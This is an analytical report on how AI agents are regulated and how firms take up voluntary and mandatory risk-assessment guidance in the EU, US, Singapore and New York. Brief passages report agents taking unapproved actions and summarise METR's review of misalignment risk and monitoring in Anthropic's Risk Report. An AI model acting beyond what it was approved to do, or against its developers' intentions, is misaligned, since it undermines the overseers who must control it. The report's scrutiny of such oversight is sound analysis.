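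The Commission has since clarified that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", which are not a separate category, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*. The wording of the law supports this, because "such as" makes the list of outputs open-ended and the outputs only have to be capable of influencing "physical or virtual environments". The invoice agent's choice to pay a supplier is a decision that affects a virtual environment, whether or not the payment itself counts as an output.

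The Act therefore seems to cover agents, but its categories arguably fit them badly. It classifies systems by intended purpose, which assumes that the provider knows what the system is for, whereas vendors sell general agents precisely because customers will find their own uses. To address this, the draft guidelines treat an unrestricted purpose as high-risk. This closes a loophole, but the strictest duties then apply because of what an office agent might do to job applicants, and the risk that it deletes files is ignored.

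Risks that arise between agents also fit the law badly. Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift towards the "orchestration layer", the part of a system that coordinates agents and their work across other systems. The Commission's rule on linked components partly does this by making the provider assess a group of agents as one system, but it helps only where the group has a high-risk purpose. The agents that grant and block refunds in IMDA's example would not be assessed together, nor would pricing agents at competing companies, although competition law could apply to the pricing agents.

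### Bank supervision in the United States

Banks were managing the risks of statistical models long before they had agents. In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under SR 26-2, a bank judges how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output. The bank might measure exposure by the size of a loan portfolio. A model whose purpose is to help meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. More material models warrant closer scrutiny, including critical review by experts who are independent enough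 to object.

These ideas would apply fairly well to agents, but a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The TrustX paper reports this exclusion correctly but also attributes it to the 2011 guidance, which appeared long before today's agents.

Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Suppose a bank's loan agent calls a conventional scoring model and then decides which documents to request and what to recommend. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent's own decisions, so the bank has to choose its controls for them. The bank could voluntarily apply the same principles to those decisions, which would at least avoid reviewing the score more carefully than the agent that acts on it.

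More guidance may follow. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the guidance in the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it also promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Bank supervision in Singapore

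The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, included agents from the start. In November 2025, it proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI and rate the materiality of each use by impact, complexity and reliance (MAS, 2025). Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* adds that institutions were to assess both inherent and residual materiality, so they would see how much their controls had achieved.

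MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Risk assessments should consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the AI has, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough when poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as with drafting emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stricter controls.

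This approach is closer to the agent frameworks than the AI Act is. Suppose a bank's agent recommends whether to approve personal loans, and the bank then lets it approve small ones on its own. Under the MAS guidelines, the bank should account for the added autonomy when it rates the risk. Under the AI Act, the agent is high-risk both before and after the change, because assessing people's creditworthiness is a listed use. The bank would still need to strengthen its oversight.

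Institutions also remain responsible for AI they buy. If they can't bring a supplier's AI within their risk appetite, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). This goes further than IMDA's framework, which treats reliance on an outside supplier as a factor to weigh.

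Under the guidelines, institutions should have oversight, inventories and risk assessments in place by October 2027, and controls for testing, monitoring and human oversight by October 2028. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. A separate framework, SAFR, already sets out one possible approach, including how to authorise an agent's actions, when a person should step in and what to record, as Fintech News Singapore reports.

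### What force supervisory guidance has

Supervisory guidance falls between voluntary advice and law, and its force varies by country. US regulators say that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". Regulators therefore can't punish a bank just for skipping a recommended review, but they could cite the omission in a case against it after a serious failure.

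MAS guidelines are not law either, and a breach carries no fine. But MAS considers how well an institution observes its guidelines when it assesses the institution's overall risk, so a bank that ignores them can expect closer supervision even if nothing has gone wrong. News reports that call the AI guidelines "rules" overstate their legal force, though the practical effect on a bank may be similar.

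### Other assessment duties

Several other laws apply to some agents without being written for them, and their triggers differ. California's privacy regulations, in effect since January 2026, require larger businesses to assess the risks before they use personal data in automated decisions about matters such as hiring, lending or housing. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A hiring agent can therefore fall outside this trigger if a recruiter understands its ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. In the EU, the same agent would be high-risk even with this review. The Californian rule encourages human review, but it also gives employers a reason to overstate how carefully their recruiters check the ranking.

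South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's approach. It requires firms to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as hiring and loan decisions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, so a popular consumer assistant could need one. The rules don't apply to tools that a firm uses only internally, such as the invoice agent.

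### Who decides and who checks

Under almost all of these regimes, including the binding ones, the firm judges its own risk. Under the AI Act, for example, the provider of a hiring agent checks it against the Act's list of high-risk uses, judges the residual risk and, in most cases, certifies its own compliance before sale. Binding regimes differ from voluntary guidance mainly in that an authority can later reject those judgments and impose a fine. SR 26-2 excludes agents but is included below for comparison.

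| Regime | Who classifies | Who sets acceptable risk | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, high-risk systems** | Legislators list the uses; the provider applies the list | The provider, under Article 9 | The provider before sale in most Annex III cases; national authorities afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches; withdrawal from the market |
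| **AI Act, systemic-risk models** | Legislators set a computing threshold; the Commission can designate others | The provider, subject to the Commission's demands | The Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; limits on market access |
| **SR 26-2 (US banks)** | The bank | The bank | The bank's own reviewers; bank examiners | None for departing from the guidance; action for violations of law or unsafe practices |
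| **MAS guidelines (Singapore)** | The institution | Its board and senior management | The institution; MAS as supervisor | No fine, but possibly a worse supervisory assessment |
| **IMDA's framework (voluntary)** | The firm | The firm | Nobody outside, unless the firm asks | None under the framework; ordinary law still applies |
| **TrustX framework (voluntary)** | The firm, using fixed scoring rules | The firm | The firm; the framework suggests outside validation for high-risk agents | None |

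## How firms take up voluntary guidance

No one can fine a firm for ignoring Singapore's framework, so its effect depends on what firms choose to do with it. Uptake has four levels. A firm endorses guidance by publicly welcoming it, commenting on it or promising to follow it. It reports when it describes its own practices, usually in answer to set questions. It changes practice when the guidance leads it to do something with its agents that it would not otherwise have done. The last level is a reduction in harm, where the firm's agents cause less damage than they would have without the guidance.

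A firm can reach any of the first three levels without reaching the next. The company with the invoice agent could sign a pledge and never publish a report. It could truthfully report that a clerk approves large payments, even though it made that rule years before the guidance appeared. Or it could add an approval step that the clerk clicks through without reading, and send out as many wrong payments as before.

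### Endorsement of Singapore's framework

Industry leaders welcomed IMDA's framework when it came out, according to PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies*. More than 60 companies went further and sent feedback on version 1.0, which takes some work. This doesn't show that they adopted the framework. A company may comment because it plans to follow the framework, wants a recommendation removed, or sells a product that the framework might favour.

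The case studies are better evidence because they describe actual practice. For example, Dayos bans its agent from handling security changes, and OCBC allows its agents only to draft. IMDA added 13 case studies for version 1.5, from organisations such as Google, Tencent, Workday, PwC and Ant International, as well as its own exercise on OpenClaw. However, firms are unlikely to volunteer case studies that went badly.

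The case studies also don't show that the framework changed any firm's practice. IMDA collected current best practices from government agencies and companies and based the framework partly on them, so a firm whose practice matches the framework may have had that practice first. A firm could show that the framework had an effect by recording when and why it made a change, for example that it removed its agent's write access in June 2026 after an assessment based on version 1.5.

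The 60 companies and 13 case studies don't show what share of firms have adopted the framework. Measuring that would require asking a random sample of firms in Singapore that use agents whether they have assessed an agent with the framework and what they changed as a result. The second question matters more because a firm can easily say yes to the first.

### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

The most systematic data on what firms report come from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code, and publishes their answers.

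According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), the OECD published 25 reports in 2025. In May 2026 it launched version 2.0 of its questionnaire, which is simpler and also takes account of agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description. Between June and September, 31 organisations reported.

Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, analysed what the 31 reports say about agents. They found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy them, from a handful of internal research agents to agentic features in thousands of product releases. The 26 reported the following:

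| What the organisation reports | Organisations | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents' capabilities | 20 | 77% |
| How its risk management over a system's life deals with agents | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessments that cover the whole system, not only the model | 8 | 31% |

An assessment of the whole system covers the agent's tools, the data and memory it can access, the systems it connects to, and the work it supports. It doesn't require a large staff. One of the eight is a micro-enterprise that checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

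The fall from 20 organisations to 8 is the most useful of these findings. Organisations that report voluntarily have good reason to mention their most thorough work, so the low number suggests that many have yet to assess their agents as whole systems. But the count relies on the organisations' own descriptions. Some of the other 18 may do such assessments without mentioning them, and some of the 8 may do them less carefully than their descriptions imply.

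By May 2026, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Even if all 31 reports came from these companies, only about three in five of them had reported by September. This share may rise, because organisations can report at any time and the OECD's next analysis will include reports received by 15 January 2027.

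Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire, fewer than half answered it in the first round, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### Self-selection and self-reporting

Organisations choose whether to report, and those with good practices have more reason to do so, which can greatly inflate the results. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents and only 250 of them have specific practices for identifying the risks. If 8% of those 250 firms and 0.8% of the other 750 report, the OECD receives 20 reports from firms with such practices and 6 from firms without. The share with such practices is then 77% among the reporting firms, as in the OECD's data, but 25% among all firms. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the reports.

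The reporting organisations are unusual in other ways. Of the 24 first-round organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, 18 had at least 250 employees, nine were Japanese and seven were American. The 26 second-round organisations with agents include firms that sell AI, which customers and critics watch more closely than, for example, a wholesaler that uses an agent to handle invoices.

Self-reporting would remain a problem even if every firm took part. Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire. They found most answers in the reports too general to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Many described simulated attacks and safety tests, but few gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked.

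This was partly because many of the questionnaire's questions only asked whether an organisation did something. The tick boxes in version 2.0 make the answers easier to count and compare, but no easier to verify than vague paragraphs.

Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to their own policy documents, even though they had the resources to answer in detail. A third of the submissions relied heavily on links. Linking saves work, but if a company later edits the linked page, readers can't tell what it claimed to be doing when it reported.

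### What practitioners say they do

The OECD interviewed people at 25 organisations in 11 countries for *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026). *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports that none of the organisations said it gave agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set checkpoint, where a person had to review or approve the next step. The organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks whose results someone could check and whose errors were limited or reversible.

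Park's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a Korean summary of the interview report, adds that organisations commonly required a person to approve irreversible actions such as payments and deletions. In customer support, for instance, an agent searched internal documents and drafted a reply, which an employee corrected and sent.

This is close to what IMDA and the cyber security agencies recommend, but the organisations may not have been acting on those recommendations. A cautious manager could decide that payments need approval without reading any framework. One of the 25 organisations was IMDA, which both uses agents and writes the guidance.

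The finding about autonomy is also weaker than it sounds. According to Park, the OECD contacted 74 organisations, so 49 did not take part, and several of those could have given their agents unrestricted autonomy without affecting the result. Even if 11% of all organisations did so, a random sample of 25 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.89²⁵). Few firms would describe their agents as unrestricted anyway, since forbidding a single action counts as a restriction.

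The report's authors are open about these limits. They describe the findings as illustrations, and as the organisations' own views rather than measured effects.

### What outsiders can find out about agents

Researchers can avoid self-selection by choosing the products themselves. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) took this approach, documenting 30 leading agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries (eight per agent). Documents about an underlying model are a poor substitute for documents about the agent itself, but according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the 30 agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own.

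The gaps could partly reflect poor searching, so the researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, as described in AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Only 23% had responded by the time of publication, and four of the responses had substantive comments. The gaps don't show that developers skip safety work, since a company may test an agent thoroughly and keep the results private. Like the Hiroshima data, the index measures reporting, but developers couldn't avoid a bad result in the index by declining to take part.

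The index also found browser agents working at autonomy levels 4 and 5, with little opportunity for people to intervene during a task. This finding and the OECD's interviews can both be true, because a firm can give an agent high autonomy and still limit its action-space, for example by restricting which accounts and websites it can use and how much money it can spend. A firm that says it "restricts autonomy" could mean that it limits either the agent's autonomy or its action-space, so outsiders learn little about the risk from that statement.

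Voluntary disclosure can also decline, so a firm's report from one year is poor evidence of what it will disclose the next. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI model developers, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The average can change because the index covers different companies or uses harder questions, so the fall doesn't prove that each company became more secretive.

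### A check on one self-assessment

Few outsiders can compare what a company publishes with what it knows. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, did so for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risks from the company's own models, including misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they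 also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's public self-report was unusually long and detailed, and its conclusion was probably correct, but it gave readers too favorable an impression of one of the company's main controls. How long a low risk rating holds may also depend on the reason for it. If the agent is safe because it can't do much, the rating may not hold for the next model, whereas a rating based on good controls could last longer.

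Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review in November, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The extra access may not explain the sharper disagreement, because the second review covered a different subject, AI that automates AI research. Even so, the disagreement is fairly specific, since it concerns whether a model had crossed a threshold that Anthropic set. Anthropic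 can also change that threshold, and its report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to its policy.

Anthropic invited outside scrutiny of its self-assessment, so the assessment is probably better than average. A firm that buys an AI agent to process invoices will rarely have an outside evaluator such as METR to check its risk register. It could get part of the benefit by asking someone from another department to read the evidence behind each low rating.

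### Surveys by companies that sell governance

Surveys reach many more firms than interviews or outside reviews do, but they are often run by companies that sell products to fix the problems they report. OneTrust, which sells governance software, ran one such survey in 2026. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents said their organisations encouraged the use of agents. That figure combines the 47% whose organisations had defined governance and controls in place with the 40% whose organisations were still developing them. Risk classification and impact assessment were the most common governance activities, but only 5% of respondents said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of their AI systems.

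The bias could go either way. OneTrust benefits if the gap between use and control looks large, while respondents may overstate their own controls. The 47% is therefore a rough figure for how many firms believe they have controls, and it doesn't show whether any framework led firms to adopt them.

Optro, which also has an AI governance business, reports a wider gap. According to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026), 58% of business leaders thought their controls were keeping pace with AI, but only 18% had active measures to reduce risk. Optro surveyed audit, risk, compliance and cyber security professionals in North America, Europe and the United Arab Emirates in four surveys between February 2025 and May 2026. The two percentages may come from different people in different months, so the difference between them does not establish that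 40% of leaders are mistaken about their own firms.

Optro found that nearly 30% of organisations had never tested what would happen if an agent failed or got out of control. Respondents can answer that question from memory, and those whose organisations have run such a test have little reason to deny it.

### Whether harm falls

Nearly half of the respondents to OneTrust's survey said that AI systems or agents had taken unapproved actions at least once in the past year. In Optro's survey, almost two-thirds of organisations reported an incident related to an agent. The figures probably differ because the surveys counted different things.

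Neither figure shows whether guidance reduces harm, and a simple comparison of firms could be misleading. Suppose two companies each have an agent that makes 30 wrong payments a year. One follows IMDA's advice on logging and finds 25 of them, while the other keeps poor logs and finds 3. In a survey, the firm that followed the advice would appear to have about eight times as many incidents. Its incident count would probably also rise in the first year after it adopted the framework, just because it was finding more of the errors.

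A large company could test the framework's controls in its own branches. If 20 branches used the same invoice agent, the company could introduce the controls in ten chosen at random, have the same independent auditor check a sample of payments in all 20, and compare losses after a year. The result would apply only to that agent and those controls, but it would be a direct measure of the fourth level of uptake.

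### Why firms adopt guidance without a legal duty

Researchers asked 11 of the first 19 organisations that reported under the Hiroshima Process why they had done so. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* describes how their reasons varied across five intended audiences: international bodies, governments and regulators, business partners, the public, and their own staff.

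Companies that sell to other businesses used their reports to inform clients and to clarify who is responsible for which risks. Salesforce, which sells business software, makes the commercial argument for reporting in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Salesforce has an interest in being seen as trustworthy, and that interest is itself a motive for reporting. Customers can also make voluntary guidance binding through contracts. If the invoice company's contract requires its vendor to follow IMDA's framework, the vendor breaches the contract when it doesn't.

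It is less clear how often customers demand this. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues recommended that governments and large buyers consider counting a good report in a supplier's favour, which suggests that buyers were not already doing so routinely.

Certification can serve the same purpose with less work for the customer, who can ask for a certificate instead of reading a report. Some small developers in the first Hiroshima round wrote their reports in the style of an audit and cited many standards, which Bogen and colleagues interpret as a way to appear more mature than their size would suggest. A certificate's value depends on what the auditor examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, doesn't show that anyone tested the agent. AIUC-1, a newer standard written for agents, better suits a buyer who wants to know how the product behaves.

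Insurance could in theory provide a stronger incentive. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to charge less when a payment limit or an approval step makes large losses less likely. But it has to know how much each control reduces losses, and the lack of failure data that makes likelihood hard to estimate makes this hard to estimate too. Without that data, an insurer might give a discount for a certificate rather than for the controls themselves, and firms would then have a reason to get the certificate as cheaply as possible.

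Firms may also expect courts to hold them liable. A white paper from the Governance Institute of Australia notes that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do and that directors keep their existing duties of care and diligence, according to IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*. Australian courts have yet to decide how this applies to agents. The white paper (Governance Institute of Australia, 2026) has a section on how a director can show that an agent's actions were reasonable and lawful. A director can do this more easily with a risk assessment based on a published framework. A law firm and a governance software company contributed to the paper, and both could gain business from worried directors, but the point about directors' duties doesn't depend on their involvement.

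Some companies report to influence later rules, or to show that they are ready for them. Reporting can have an effect quickly when the guidance is revised often. Companies that commented on the first version of IMDA's guidance could see changes within four months. Firms with the time to comment therefore help decide what counts as good practice for everyone else, including the small foreign suppliers whose invoices an AI agent delays.

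Firms' other motives for adopting voluntary guidance are hard to separate from the influence of existing and expected laws. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations that felt no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%. Much seemingly voluntary adoption may therefore be preparation for a legal duty, or a result of complying with one in another country.

Many of the firms interviewed said that preparing a report, which made departments agree on terms and responsibilities, was as valuable as publishing it. This is one of the few hints that reporting can change practice, although the evidence is the firms' own accounts.

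### When adoption is symbolic

Most of these motives give a firm reason to appear careful. A customer, regulator or prospective employee usually sees the report or certificate, not the agent's permissions, so a firm that cares only about appearances will spend its money on the documents. Bogen and colleagues warn that unless it is known how companies carry out what they describe, both readers and companies may come to treat the reports as public relations.

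Firms don't always want their reports to be compared. When researchers presented a draft scoring system for the Hiroshima reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected that rankings would discourage participation and lead firms to write their reports to score well. This concern is reasonable, since a low score for an honest report would encourage other firms to be less honest or to stop reporting. But without any comparison, a careful firm gains little over a careless one that writes well. Checking a few specific claims in each report, such as whether a stated approval step exists, would avoid both problems better than ranking whole reports.

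Firms can also weaken their promises when keeping them becomes burdensome. Leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where they agreed to publish policies on when a model's risks would be intolerable. Anthropic already had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the third version broke promises many people had relied on, and that it is a plan rather than a set of commitments because the company can change it at any time. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objects in particular that the company gave up its commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

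Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin with a list of things the company had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very strictly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these actions came at a substantial cost, but also finds several of the criticisms fair. The exchange suggests that whether a firm has given something up is a better test of adoption than any pledge or report, because a firm that adopts guidance only symbolically has no reason to delay a product or leave a profitable task to people.

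Some firms' adoption of voluntary guidance goes beyond paperwork. Dayos still has people handle a tenth of its IT tickets, and OCBC pays staff to check every memo its agents draft. In OneTrust's survey, governance, risk or review requirements slowed, paused or complicated agentic workflows more often than any other kind of AI project. OneTrust sells a faster way through these reviews, which may be why it included the finding, but reviews that sometimes stop a project still have a practical effect.

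## Whether firms do more under mandatory rules

Some firms limit their agents even though no law requires it. To find out whether a law would make more firms do so, a researcher would have to compare similar firms with and without a legal requirement, measure the same practice in both groups and know how many firms each group contains. If 90% of Singapore's banks assessed every new agent but only 40% of its wholesalers did, for example, bank supervision might explain the gap, but so might the risk departments that banks had long before they had agents.

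There may not yet be a fair comparison of how firms assess the risks of agents with and without mandatory rules. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so no firm has had to meet them. The closest evidence from AI comes from New York City, where employers have had to audit some hiring software since July 2023.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or to evaluate staff for promotion. Every year, an independent auditor has to check the tool for bias by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

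*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that only applicants receive.

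The study can't show how many of the 373 employers without a report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. The compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered none of the 373. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the firm can tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

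The researchers also asked the employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City. This was a change in practice, but it did not affect applicants in other cities.

The same problem would arise with a hiring agent, much as it does under California's privacy regulations. Two employers could rank applicants with identical agents, and only the one that admits to giving the ranking more weight than any other factor would need an audit. The AI Act's requirements are harder to avoid this way, because human review doesn't take a ranking out of the high-risk class, and a provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasons.

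### Why an employer might hide an audit

Local Law 144 requires employers to report a tool's bias but doesn't forbid them from using a biased tool. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, for example, the ratio is 70%. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* analysed, only nine were below 80%.

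Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers may also have kept bad results private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 80%. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That choice may have made financial sense, since the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost far more.

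The law therefore gives employers with the worst tools the strongest incentive not to comply. A law that required firms to publish safety tests of their agents, but not to fix the problems found, would create the same incentive.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. These involved issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law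 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. One company can have several problems, so the count doesn't show how many of the 32 companies broke the law.

The 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit. Both reviews therefore left out employers that had published nothing, where violations could be more serious.

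Complaints were unlikely to expose those employers either. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The hotline told one tester to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would not see much evidence if most complaints never reached it.

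The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. *Null Compliance* had criticized the law for giving the agency no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it.

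Even with better enforcement, the audits would be uneven. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. These gaps would matter even more for agents, whose behaviour also depends on their tools, permissions and instructions. An auditor who tested a hiring agent without its web search could miss bias in which candidates it finds online.

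We know about the flaws in New York because state auditors could inspect the city's records. No auditor has comparable access to the firms behind the voluntary Hiroshima reports, so those firms may look better only because nobody has examined them as closely. This evidence therefore doesn't show that mandates work worse than voluntary schemes.

### Assessments under data protection law

Data protection has a longer record, with both voluntary and mandatory versions of the same kind of assessment. Many companies carried out privacy impact assessments voluntarily before 2018, when the GDPR made data protection impact assessments compulsory for high-risk uses of personal data.

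*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 professionals in 17 countries who conduct, review or advise on these assessments. One American consultant called companies' voluntary assessments "much looser" than those that US government agencies were required to make. This is one person's opinion, and agencies differ from companies in ways besides this requirement.

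Several interviewees also said that a voluntary assessment covers risks to the organisation, while one under the GDPR covers risks to the people whose data the organisation uses. For the online shop's refund agent, a voluntary assessment would cover the harm a leak of customer records would do to the shop, and a GDPR assessment would cover the harm to the customers. Other interviewees thought the two kinds of assessment were much the same in practice.

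The legal duty has not guaranteed good assessments. Wairimu and colleagues report that organisations rarely follow established methods and often make up their own process. Interviewees also thought assessments neglected the interests of the people they were supposed to protect. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional contacts, so the interviews are evidence that these problems occur but can't establish how common they are.

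An earlier comparison, *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023), found that manuals and templates helped companies demonstrate compliance more than they helped them think about data protection. Companies claimed to comply fully but offered weak evidence, such as having trained their staff. Practitioners also found likelihood harder to assess than impact, as people assessing AI agents do, and a legal duty to rate likelihood doesn't give them the data they lack.

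### Preparing for the AI Act

Surveys of firms' readiness for the AI Act seem to conflict. Soon after the Act entered into force in August 2024, a Deloitte survey of 500 managers in Germany found that 26.2% of companies had begun actively preparing, according to Tech Monitor. In 2025, a survey by CRIF, EY and Business Circle found that 64% of companies had taken little or no action, according to Vienna.at. By February 2026, over 70% of medium and large companies in Poland were taking action, according to an EY survey covered by Poland Insight (2026). Two months later, the advisory firm Vision Compliance (2026) reported that 78% of organisations had taken no meaningful steps.

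The last two figures could both be right. EY relied on what companies said about themselves, and a company that had held one meeting with its lawyers might say it was taking action. Vision Compliance judged whether the steps were meaningful. It also assessed only its own clients, some of which presumably hired it because they were unprepared. Both firms sell advice, so neither is neutral.

The Polish survey is the more useful of the two because EY has repeated it. The share of companies taking action rose by 13 percentage points in a year, while firms still expected the high-risk duties to begin in August 2026. That rise would fit with firms acting because a deadline was approaching. The EU has since postponed those duties, and another round of the survey could show whether companies slowed down.

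Smaller studies add little evidence. *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) screened 50 European AI companies and found that 96% had no public position on the Act, but the screeners didn't contact the companies, so they couldn't see private preparations. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey with 15 respondents, most organisations were at an early stage and relied on manual checklists, although four in five respondents named legal and liability risks as a main concern about non-compliance.

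### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

The best test of a voluntary programme comes from an older industry, chemicals. US chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989, when public trust in them was falling after disasters such as the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt more than 100 management practices. But members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short. The codes also set no pollution targets, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

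In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used official emissions data from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of each size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each facility's actual emissions were above or below that level.

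The study found no sign that membership helped. Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began and then improved more slowly than non-members, though King and Lenox are cautious about the second finding. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a model that looked only at changes within each firm, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier.

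The chemical industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among firms that weren't members of Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to those firms.

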